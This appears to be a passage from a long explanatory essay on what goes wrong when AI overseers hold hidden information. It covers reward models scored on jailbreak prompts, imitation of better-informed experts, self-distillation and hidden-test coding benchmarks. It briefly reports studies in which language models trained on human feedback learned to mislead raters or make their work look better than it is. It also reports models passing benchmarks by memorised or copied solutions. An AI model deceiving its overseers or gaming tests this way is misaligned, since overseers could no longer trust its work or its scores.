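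As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a distribution of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model was not given the criterion. The method detected that some information was missing. The visible text could explain 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

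They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. One version of the new method, when it scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated distribution, did so for 13.4 per cent. It judged helpfulness with 66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model. These 2023 figures measure the reward models' preferences, not how often a finished chatbot would give harmful answers.

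Later research studied raters who know too little rather than too much. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Lang and colleagues that when raters see only part of what an AI system did, training on their judgments can lead the system to make its work look better than it is. They also cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people.

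## What if the agent has to copy an overseer who knows more?

An agent can also learn without grades through imitation learning, in which developers record the overseer's choices and train the agent to make the same ones. The agent still averages over what it doesn't know, but it averages the overseer's choices instead of the values of its own options. The averaging argument fails here because, even if each choice was right in the state where the overseer made it, a mixture of those choices can be a poor policy for an agent that can't see the state.

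In the example with plans A, B and C, an overseer who sees the state chooses A in G and B in H, and never C. Imitation training commonly uses log loss, the same logarithmic penalty as in forecasting, and applies it to the probability the agent gave to the plan the overseer chose.

1. If the agent gives A probability q and B probability r, its average log loss is −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ r.
2. Any probability given to C leaves less for A and B and raises the loss, so the agent learns to give C none.
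3. The loss is then lowest at q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, where it is 0.971 bits.
4. An agent that saw the state could predict every choice and reduce the loss to zero. The 0.971 bits are the mutual information between the overseer's choice and the hidden state, and no amount of training removes them.

An agent that draws its plans with these probabilities expects 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 5.36. One that always copies the overseer's commonest choice picks A and expects 6. Both do worse than the 7 for plan C, which the overseer never demonstrates. An overseer who knew less would be a better model to copy:

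| What the overseer sees | Overseer's choices | Overseer expects | Agent matching the frequencies expects | Unavoidable log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Messenger, 80 per cent reliable | A 56%, C 44% | 7.88 | 6.44 | 0.990 |
| The state | A 60%, B 40% | 9.2 | 5.36 | 0.971 |

The log loss is a poor measure of how much value the agent gives up. It is slightly higher in the second row than in the third, although the agent does better in the second. If an overseer tossed a coin to choose between two plans that were both worth 7, the agent could not avoid a log loss of one bit, but it would still get 7 by copying the overseer's frequencies.

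### Christiano's case against mimicry

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. He imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, so that both have the same range of actions. He notes that the human has inputs the AI lacks, but expects these to be "naturally absorbed into the prediction problem", since the agent can predict the human's behaviour from its own sensor readings. He is right about prediction, because 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B is the best possible forecast without the state, but problems arise when the agent acts on that forecast.

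Christiano thinks the copycat's main advantage is safety, because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. Hidden information weakens this guarantee too. In 48 per cent of cases, the agent that matches frequencies chooses A in state H or B in state G, which the informed overseer would never do.

His own objection concerns a difference in ability. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials and knocks them over in the other 5 per cent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. A robot that always knocks them over matches the human's behaviour 5 per cent of the time, while one that always stacks them slowly never matches it. Many standard measures of similarity therefore give a higher score to the robot that always fails. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the human never does this, just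 as the informed overseer never chooses plan C.

Christiano responded by falling back on maximisation. The agent could infer the human's goal and pursue it, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either method would give the slow robot credit for stacking the blocks. He still thought it was worth trying to fix imitation, because maximisation has its own dangers.

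### Meeting halfway

One attempted fix is for the human to act in a way that the agent can copy. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, describes a game between Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system and the evaluator. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced each result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds, and Arthur could then match him.

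The game can also handle hidden information. Suppose the task is to choose a plan worth at least 7 in the actual state, which Hugh and Eva can see but Arthur cannot. Hugh can succeed with plan A in state G, plan B in state H, or plan C in either state, while Arthur can be sure of success only with C. Hugh has a reason to choose C if Eva takes it as a sign of Arthur, and Arthur has a reason to choose it if she takes it as a sign of Hugh. Either way, one of them starts using C and the other can follow.

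If the task is instead to choose a plan worth at least 8, Arthur has no reliable way to do it, and nothing Hugh demonstrates will help. Christiano says the scheme can teach whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do, meaning tasks that both can complete in ways Eva can't tell apart. The intersection may be much weaker than either of them. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can't move at all, even though both of them can.

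Christiano liked the scheme because only Hugh, who decides how to do the task, optimises for consequences in the outside world. But Hugh must understand Eva's judgments well enough to adjust his behaviour to them, Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in strength, and someone must choose a task that Arthur is able to do. Going beyond the intersection would take repeated rounds of training like those Christiano proposed for approval-directed agents, and he was less certain that they would work here.

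### Experts who know too much to follow

Researchers in robotics and machine learning face the same problem when they train an agent to copy a better-informed teacher. For example, a navigation program with a full map can show a robot the shortest route, but the robot will have only its camera. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and agent the "imitation gap". They prove that an agent able to represent any policy based on its own observations will learn the average of the teacher's policies over all the states it can't tell apart.

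Their first example has four doors. The first door always has a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. One of the other three has a reward of 2, and the remaining two each have a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is and opens that door at once. An agent that copies the expert picks among the last three doors at random and gets an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. The agent would do best to learn the code and get 1, but it never sees the code because the expert never uses it.

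In another example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A sensible agent without this knowledge would pick a direction and keep to it until it could see whether the goal was there. But the expert goes left in half of its runs and right in the other half, so an agent that imitates it learns to step left or right at random until it can see an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, the sensible agent needs 19 steps on average and the imitator needs 91.

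Weihs and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. The student was close to optimal when both saw equally far, but did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The largest differences were not always the most harmful, which they attribute to changes in the student's behaviour during training.

Weihs and colleagues propose having the agent imitate the teacher only where imitation can succeed. They train an auxiliary copy of the agent only to predict the teacher's actions. Where the copy predicts well, the main agent mostly imitates, and elsewhere it mostly learns from rewards. On the task with the doors, this method earned a reward of 1, compared with −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for pure reinforcement learning. In a realistic simulator, agents trained this way reached a given point in 88 per cent of trials, compared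 with 77 per cent for imitation and 79 per cent for reinforcement learning. When the agent had to find an object instead, reinforcement learning did slightly better in the end, with a success rate of 32 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for this method and 14 per cent for pure imitation.

Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, study experts whose extra information lets them earn more reward than any policy without it. Like Weihs and colleagues, they use rewards from the environment when following the expert is not enough. The averaging argument then holds again in those situations, but only if somebody can supply the rewards.

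An expert's demonstrations often leave out the search for information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit from an expert who knows which fruit is ripe. The robot should turn a doubtful fruit around to inspect it before picking it, but the expert never demonstrates this because he doesn't need to. The paper proposes inferring rewards from the demonstrations together with prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring. The same problem arises with the three plans. If the agent could give up 1 unit to see the state, the best it could do would rise from 7 to 8.2, but an overseer who already sees the state would never make that trade.

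An agent can sometimes imitate an expert successfully even when the two see different things. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a test for whether imitation is possible, based on a diagram of which variables influence which. Passing the test is necessary and sufficient when the diagram is all that anyone knows about the environment. Even when the test is not passed, the data in the expert's record can sometimes make imitation possible.

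### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Over a series of decisions, an agent that imitates an expert may be able to work out what the expert knew. But an expert's choices reveal what the expert knows, so a model trained on them learns to treat choices as evidence. When the agent chooses for itself, the model may mistakenly treat that choice as evidence too.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's record learns, correctly, that the expert's box always has the prize. If the agent doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random, the model still predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is one half.

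The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but give no evidence about the hidden state. The agent should update its beliefs only on what it observes afterwards. Ortega and colleagues add that a record of actions and observations may not be enough to do this correctly. The modeller also has to know which hidden facts caused the expert's actions.

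The error can get worse with experience. Suppose one of five levers is correct, and the expert pulls it 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent. After every pull, a light shows whether the lever was right, with 80 per cent accuracy. The agent pulls a lever at random and the light shows "wrong". The agent's probability that this lever is correct should fall from 20 per cent to about 6. But if it treats its own pull as the expert's, it reasons that an expert is 36 times as likely to pull a given lever when it is correct as when it is not, which outweighs the light's 4-to-1 evidence against the lever. Its probability therefore rises to 69 per cent, and to 95 per cent if it pulls the same lever again and the light again shows "wrong".

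Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran simulations of this kind in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. With some settings, agents that learned only from recordings of the expert chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, so they were right one time in five even after 2,000 pulls. Small changes in the settings could switch an agent between this behaviour and matching the expert. Recordings of less accurate experts worked over a wider range of settings. In the example, if the expert were right only 40 per cent of the time, a report of "wrong" would lower the agent's confidence, as it should.

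Agents did much better when training took into account that they had made the earlier choices themselves. One such training method is DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. In the simulations, agents trained on their own behaviour matched the expert wherever the light gave any information. Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a speed only the expert knew. Remembering recent actions and observations made robots trained on recordings do worse, but it helped robots trained with DAgger predict the expert.

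Swamy and colleagues prove that an agent copying a better-informed expert can match the expert's long-run average performance if it can learn enough from its observations to identify the hidden fact and can recover from its early mistakes. Past observations can't help if the hidden fact changes at every step and affects only that step.

These conditions matter a lot in the example with three plans. In a single decision, matching the overseer's frequencies loses 1.64 units compared with the best effort. Suppose instead that the agent makes 100 decisions while the state stays the same, and sees the result of each plan it chooses. The result of its first choice, A or B, reveals the state, and it can then copy the overseer exactly. It averages (5.36 + 99 × 9.2)/100, or about 9.16. An agent that kept choosing C would learn nothing and average 7.

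### When people disagree by mistake

Language models begin by imitating a very large number of people. Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that such a model can do better than the people it copies, and gives five reasons. The simplest is that human answers are noisy. If people's errors are independent, a model that gives the average answer makes smaller errors than a typical person.

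Averaging the overseer's choices harms the agent when the overseer is informed, but helps when the overseer is merely inconsistent. Suppose a record shows that an overseer chose plan A 60 per cent of the time and plan B 40 per cent. If the overseer saw the state, they expected 9.2 units, and an agent that always copies the most common choice expects 3.2 units less. If the overseer saw nothing and was merely inconsistent, they expected 5.36, and the agent expects 0.64 more. The frequencies are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from them alone whether the variation came from knowledge or error.

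Cunningham's second reason is that people tend to write about what they know. The question therefore indicates what kind of knowledge the writer had, and a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. He notes that this works badly on topics where the least accurate people write the most.

These two effects could make a model better than the average person, and even better overall than the best individual. Cunningham argues that to beat the best person on each question, a model would need to combine answers in a way that amounts to inference, start from better assumptions than people do, or use tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to state. He found little clear evidence of such performance when he wrote.

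### Answers the model does not know

An imitation gap can also teach a language model to hallucinate, or make things up. Suppose people write example answers to questions about birthdays and look up every date, so their answers are confident and correct. A model with no information about a particular person fits these examples best by spreading its probability over all 365 dates and giving almost none to "I don't know", because the writers never gave that answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a guess scores about −0.99 on average, while admitting ignorance, the equivalent of plan C, scores 0.

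Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained a language model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than those that fitted what it already knew. Its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the added errors.

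In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that even training on error-free text leads to some hallucination. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen often enough. By their analysis, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will be wrong about at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays after its initial training. They argue that models keep hallucinating after later training and testing because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is a form of the rule that rewards only what is best in hindsight, and a model must guess to do well under it.

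### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

In 2026, many researchers tested imitation of an informed teacher directly, using on-policy self-distillation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both student and teacher. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The teacher receives both the problem and its worked solution. At each word of the student's answer, the teacher gives probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

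This method is attractive because the student gets feedback on every word, whereas GRPO typically gives one reward for the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues report that their method matched GRPO on competition mathematics while generating far less text. In one comparison, it used at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with up to 16,000 for GRPO.

The student can't match the teacher exactly, for the same reason that the agent can't predict whether the overseer will choose A or B. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the training loss has two parts. One measures how far the student is from the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might have seen, and training can reduce this to zero. The other is the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the solution, which the student can't reduce. *Overcoming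 Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result. It also reports that a small teacher that saw the solution rescued 77 per cent of the student's failed attempts, compared with 37 per cent for the student alone.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of ones and zeros that are all the same. At first the student writes each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds 1 time in 512. The teacher sees the student's whole string and recommends the string's last digit at every position. If the teacher wrote a string itself, it would repeat that digit and always succeed. But the student can't foresee its own last digit, so at each position the teacher's advice is equally likely to be one or zero, and the student keeps writing at random. The student could have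 succeeded without any hidden information by repeating its own first digit. It would have learned to do this from complete strings written by the teacher, so the obstacle here is training on the learner's own behaviour, which helped with the levers.

Yang and colleagues found that when they trained a model that works with text and images by self-distillation, its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that only the teacher could see. When they instead used a larger teacher with the same input as the student, the gap between them kept shrinking. They attribute the decline to small errors that individual solutions introduce into each update. They prove that these errors average to zero but argue, without a full proof, that they still accumulate. In their revised method, the correctness of the final answer determines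 whether training makes a word more or less likely, and the informed teacher affects only by how much. This raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.69 per cent over the starting model.

An informed teacher also has little reason to hesitate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 fairly hard problems. Without the solutions, its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens and contained 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe". With the solutions, they averaged about 1,900 tokens and contained 9 such words. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers of each kind and tested it without solutions. These are the percentages it got right:

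| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, but those written with access to the solution left out the checking and changes of direction that a model needs when it doesn't know the solution. The fruit-picking expert leaves out something similar by never turning a fruit around. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect of this style more directly by training two models on their own correct reasoning with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Their scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and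 four problems respectively.

The effect depends on the subject. Kim and colleagues show that self-distillation quickly improved results in chemistry while shortening the answers. They suggest that confident reasoning is enough when the training tasks cover a narrow range and the test resembles them, but that it does harm on varied or unfamiliar problems. What the teacher sees may also matter. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, attributes the harm to the kind of privileged information rather than to self-distillation itself. One alternative it describes is a list of criteria for a good answer, which does not impose a particular path. In *DAPD* (2026), performance was preserved with the same kind of teacher when the student's side also saw the completed answer during training, which suggests that the difference in information caused the harm.

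Even when students improve, the teacher's access to the solution may not be the reason. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. On problems the models had failed 12 times in a row, seeing the solution raised the teachers' accuracy from at most 3 per cent to between 41 and 64 per cent. But teachers with the solution caught only 13 to 26 per cent of faulty attempts when asked whether a student's work so far was correct.

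Qiu and Agarwal then compared teachers that saw the solution with teachers that saw only the problem. The largest gains came when the teacher used the model's "thinking" mode, which allows extended reasoning before the answer, and the student didn't. In that set-up, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than those whose teachers saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the middle-sized model and 8.6 points for the largest. For the smallest, the difference was too small to be reliable. When the students were also tested in thinking mode, the differences were small and neither kind of teacher was consistently better. The students seem to have learned mainly from the teacher's way of reasoning, which needed no private information.

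## What if the overseer hides how it grades?

So far, the overseer's private information has been about the task or the world. An overseer may also keep its grading secret. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a program that converts dates between formats, then runs 20 hidden tests on it. If each test gives the program a date and compares the result with the correct one, the agent knows the standard, which is that the program should work for every date, but not which dates will be tested. If the tests also fail any program whose main function isn't called "normalise_date", a name that wasn't in the request, the agent doesn't know the standard.

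Hiding the dates mainly hurts an agent that would prepare only for the check. A program that handles 90 per cent of dates passes 18 of 20 randomly chosen tests on average, so the agent can raise its expected score only by handling more dates. If it had seen the list, it could have stored the 20 answers instead of writing a working program. Hiding the function name hurts an agent that did everything the developer asked. The agent can weigh the names that the tests might require, but even the most likely one is probably wrong, and guessing names doesn't improve the program.

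### Announcing what a test covers

Schools must decide whether to hide what a test will cover. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this choice to deterring drivers from speeding, and finds that the best rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When learning is hard for students, the school should announce exactly what the test requires, to concentrate their incentives on that material.

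Suppose a course has ten topics and the test covers two. A student gains 10 units for each tested topic they know. Learning a topic subtracts 1 unit for a quick student and 5 for a slow one. If the school announces the two topics, each is worth 10 units and the others are worth nothing. If it keeps them secret, every topic has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing and is worth 2 units on average.

| Student | Topics announced | Topics secret |
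|---|---|---|
| Quick (1 unit per topic) | Learns 2, net gain 18 | Learns 10, net gain 10 |
| Slow (5 units per topic) | Learns 2, net gain 10 | Learns none, net gain 0 |

If the school keeps its grading method secret, the quick student learns five times as much and the slow student gives up. In a mixed class, secrecy raises the average number of topics learned only if more than 20 per cent of the students are quick. Both students would prefer the school to announce its method, but the slow one loses more from secrecy, and the school gains nothing in return.

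The school could instead raise the stakes, much as an overseer who inspects rarely can raise the penalty. At 30 units per tested topic, learning a topic is worth 6 units on average when the test is secret, and the slow student learns all ten. A student who only has time for three topics still learns three, however high the stakes, and expects a mark of 30 per cent. That mark is low but accurate, because the student knows 30 per cent of the course. If the school announced the topics, the same student could get 100 per cent by learning only 20 per cent of the course.

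### Hiding how much each task counts

An overseer can also reveal what it measures but hide how much each measure counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Bentham, who wanted to hide the content of civil service examinations so that candidates would study everything. They also describe how people exploit published criteria, as when some law schools cut their numbers of full-time students to raise their median test scores in a ranking. Such cases show that people game known criteria, but not that hiding the criteria is worth the drawbacks.

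Ederer and colleagues model a worker who divides effort between two tasks for an employer who wants both done. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays a known rate per unit for each. If the two rates are equal, the worker does only the easier task. The employer could pay more for the harder task, but doesn't know which one that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with known rates makes both types of worker put effort into both tasks, because a worker can pick the contract that pays more for the easier task and do only that.

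Now suppose a coin toss decides which task the employer pays for, and the worker doesn't know the result while working. A worker who does only one task will earn either full pay or nothing for it. A risk-averse worker, who would accept a lower average in return for less variation, can hedge by doing some of each. If the employer pays a rate β for the chosen task and nothing for the other, the model implies that

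effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = ln λ / (rβ),

provided the worker does both. Here λ is how many times as costly the harder task is per unit of effort, and r measures the worker's risk aversion. With λ = 1.2 and β = 10, the results are as follows. The known rates are set so that the total cost of effort is the same in every row.

| Pay | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Sure pay the worker would give up to avoid the coin toss |
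|---|---|---|---|
| Known, equal rates | 4.5 | 0 | – |
| Coin toss, r = 0.01 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Coin toss, r = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.04 |

The more risk-averse worker bears less risk from the coin toss because they divide their effort more evenly. But the employer still has to compensate the worker for the remaining risk. Measurement errors also matter more, since good luck on one task no longer offsets bad luck on the other.

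Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss does worse than a suitable known contract if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both, or if the employer cares too little about balance. The coin toss can beat every known contract in their comparison when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the measurement errors are very small or closely correlated. In the limit, the employer does almost as well as if they knew which task the worker found easier.

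This kind of secrecy has no effect on an agent that maximises its expected reward, as many AI agents are trained to do. Such an agent is risk-neutral, so it averages over the hidden weights, as the averaging argument assumes. It treats the coin toss as a known rate of 5 for each task and puts all its effort into the easier one.

The results also depend on the employer using simple pay formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that for any coin-toss contract, a more complicated contract, known to the worker, could give the same incentives and cost the employer less. They exclude such contracts partly because people find them hard to understand, which may matter less for an AI agent. An overseer who wanted balanced effort could, for example, openly reward the lower of the agent's two scores.

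### Grades that nobody else can check

Sometimes the overseer can't reveal the standard because it rests on a personal judgment. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) studies pay that depends on such judgments. Suppose an employer promises a 10-unit bonus for good work, and only the employer can tell whether the work was good. The employer can save 10 units by calling good work bad. A worker who expects this has no reason to make an effort.

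Lang (2023) quotes MacLeod's conclusion that no contract can get the employer to report its judgment honestly if everything the employer pays goes to the worker. One solution is for the employer to pay 10 units in every case, to the worker if the work was good and to a charity if it was bad, so that the employer gains nothing by lying. But if honest work looks bad 20 per cent of the time, the employer and worker together lose an average of 2 units to the charity. MacLeod also finds that the best contract varies pay less than it would if others could verify the worker's performance.

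*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited* (Chen, Chen and Ho, 2016) models an employer and a worker who receive correlated signals about the worker's performance. It shows that when the worker is risk-averse and the employer's signal is sufficiently more precise, the worker's pay should depend only on the employer's signal. So a better-informed overseer can be the right sole judge, as long as it has reason to report honestly. An employer can save on wages by understating performance, but an overseer in AI training normally pays nothing to give a high score, so this motive for lying is usually absent.

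An employer may also prefer to judge imprecisely. In *Vague by Design* (2021), the employer and the worker are both learning how much effort matters. Precise evaluation speeds up this learning, which makes the worker more expensive to motivate later. The employer does best by punishing every bad performance but not recognising every good one. Tough evaluation also keeps an overconfident worker overconfident, which benefits the employer. This employer gains from slowing the worker's learning, whereas an overseer in AI training usually wants the agent to learn.

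### Guessing a secret rule

People who don't know how an institution judges them often try to find out. In Germany, for instance, volunteers pooled their data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when applicants infer a hidden rule from examples and change their applications to suit it. Earlier research on "strategic classification" had assumed that applicants knew the rule.

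In their model, an applicant gets 1 unit if approved and −1 if denied, so a change that secures approval is worthwhile if it costs less than 2 units. Suppose loan applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those with 60 or more will repay. Raising a score by 10 points, perhaps by opening more credit cards, costs 1 unit and doesn't affect whether the applicant repays. If the bank openly approves everyone with at least 60, applicants with scores between 40 and 60 will raise them to 60, and the bank will wrongly approve that 20 per cent of applicants. A robust rule allows for this by setting the threshold at 80. Everyone who will repay can reach 80 for at most 2 units, and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

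Now suppose the bank uses the robust rule but keeps it secret, and applicants conclude from other people's results that the threshold is 79. They are wrong about only 1 per cent of possible scores. But applicants with scores from 60 to 79 raise them only to 79, and those just below 80 leave theirs alone because they think they are already safe. The bank denies all of them. It now misjudges 20 per cent of applicants, most of whom have also paid to change their scores.

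Ghalme and colleagues call this increase in errors the "price of opacity". Here it is 20 percentage points. A small misunderstanding has a large effect because applicants cluster right where they believe the threshold is. If they overestimated the threshold by one point instead, only those between 60 and 61 would give up, and the increase would be 1 percentage point. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes because the rule is secret is denied but would have been approved under a public rule. In an experiment with a large set of loan applications, they found that the price of opacity could be quite high and that secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from.

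Hiding the rule can also reduce the bank's errors. If the bank used the simple threshold of 60 and applicants guessed 59, those who couldn't repay would stop at 59, and the bank would make no mistakes instead of misjudging 20 per cent. But the bank can't count on this, since it doesn't know what applicants will guess. Ghalme and colleagues show that if a bank can anticipate the guess, it can design a robust rule around it.

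In their model, applicants act on a single best guess, but an applicant who averaged over the possible rules would do better. If applicants thought the threshold was equally likely to be 79, 80 or 81, those with scores above 61 would aim for 81, because the extra point lowers their payoff by only 0.1 units and removes a 1 in 3 chance of denial. The price of opacity would fall from 20 percentage points to 1. Here, averaging limits the harm from a secret rule because the possible thresholds are close together and applicants lose little by aiming for the highest.

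### Coding tests that reject correct answers

A coding agent often has no such option when a test depends on an unstated detail. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real fixes to open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests that it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

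| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

Unstated requirements therefore account for 75 of the 82 faulty problems. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4 per cent, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. But these 82 alone make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark.

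One of them concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. According to the description, the tool should read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who originally solved the problem wrote a new function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. The hidden tests import that function by name, so if a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

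In another case, the original programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) suggests that such problems probably arise because programmers write these tests to check their own changes, not to define what any correct solution must do. If a test requires the original function name, the agent's task is partly to imitate the original programmer, and as in other imitation tasks, it may fail to predict an arbitrary choice.

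### When a model already knows the hidden answer

A model can also pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. OpenAI noticed that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, which is in the public release notes. OpenAI then tested three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems.

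An unstated requirement can therefore favour a model that has memorised more over one that programs better. Suppose 16.4 per cent of the problems have such requirements. A model that solves 90 per cent of the other problems but none of these scores about 75 per cent. A weaker model that solves only 80 per cent of the others, but solves half of these because it has memorised their requirements, also scores about 75 per cent.

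OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited its 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. After a closer review by AI agents and a researcher, OpenAI judged 200 to be broken (27.4 per cent). A separate review by five engineers per problem put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30 per cent and has withdrawn its recommendation.

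Some of the broken problems don't hurt the agent, because their tests check too little and an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Another 24.7 per cent has a different main fault, such as tests that are too strict, requirements missing from the description, or a description that points the model in the wrong direction. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that classed a similar share, 15 to 24 per cent, as unsolvable.

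A model that failed all of that 24.7 per cent could score at most 75.3 per cent, but the best score had already reached 80.3, so models must have passed some of these problems by guessing well or finding the answer elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

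An agent can sometimes infer a detail that the description leaves out. OpenAI's reviewers could inspect the surrounding code, which let them separate details that a model could reasonably infer from those it could only guess. For example, if every function in a project follows the same naming pattern, a capable agent can work out what to call a new one. A less capable agent may miss the pattern, in which case the requirement is effectively hidden from it.

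The same faults would affect an agent trained on these tests. If a test rejects every solution the agent writes, the agent learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, because no answer scores above the group's average. If one attempt uses the required name by chance, training makes that name more likely, along with everything else in that attempt. Developers can prevent this without revealing the tests. In the pyreverse case, they could tell the agent to provide a function called "get_annotation" and specify what it should return, but keep secret which programs the tests will use it on.

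## What if the overseer can predict the agent?

An overseer who knows an agent's program, or has watched it for long enough, may be able to predict its next move. This private information hurts the agent most in a game like matching pennies, where the agent and the overseer show heads or tails at the same time. The agent wins 1 unit from the overseer if their choices differ and loses 1 if they match.

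If the overseer correctly predicts the agent's move with probability p, the agent's average payoff is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is 0 if the overseer is only guessing, −0.5 if the overseer is right 75 per cent of the time, and −1 if the overseer is always right. In the earlier zero-sum games, the overseer's advantage came from knowing the state of the world, but here it comes only from predicting the agent's next move.

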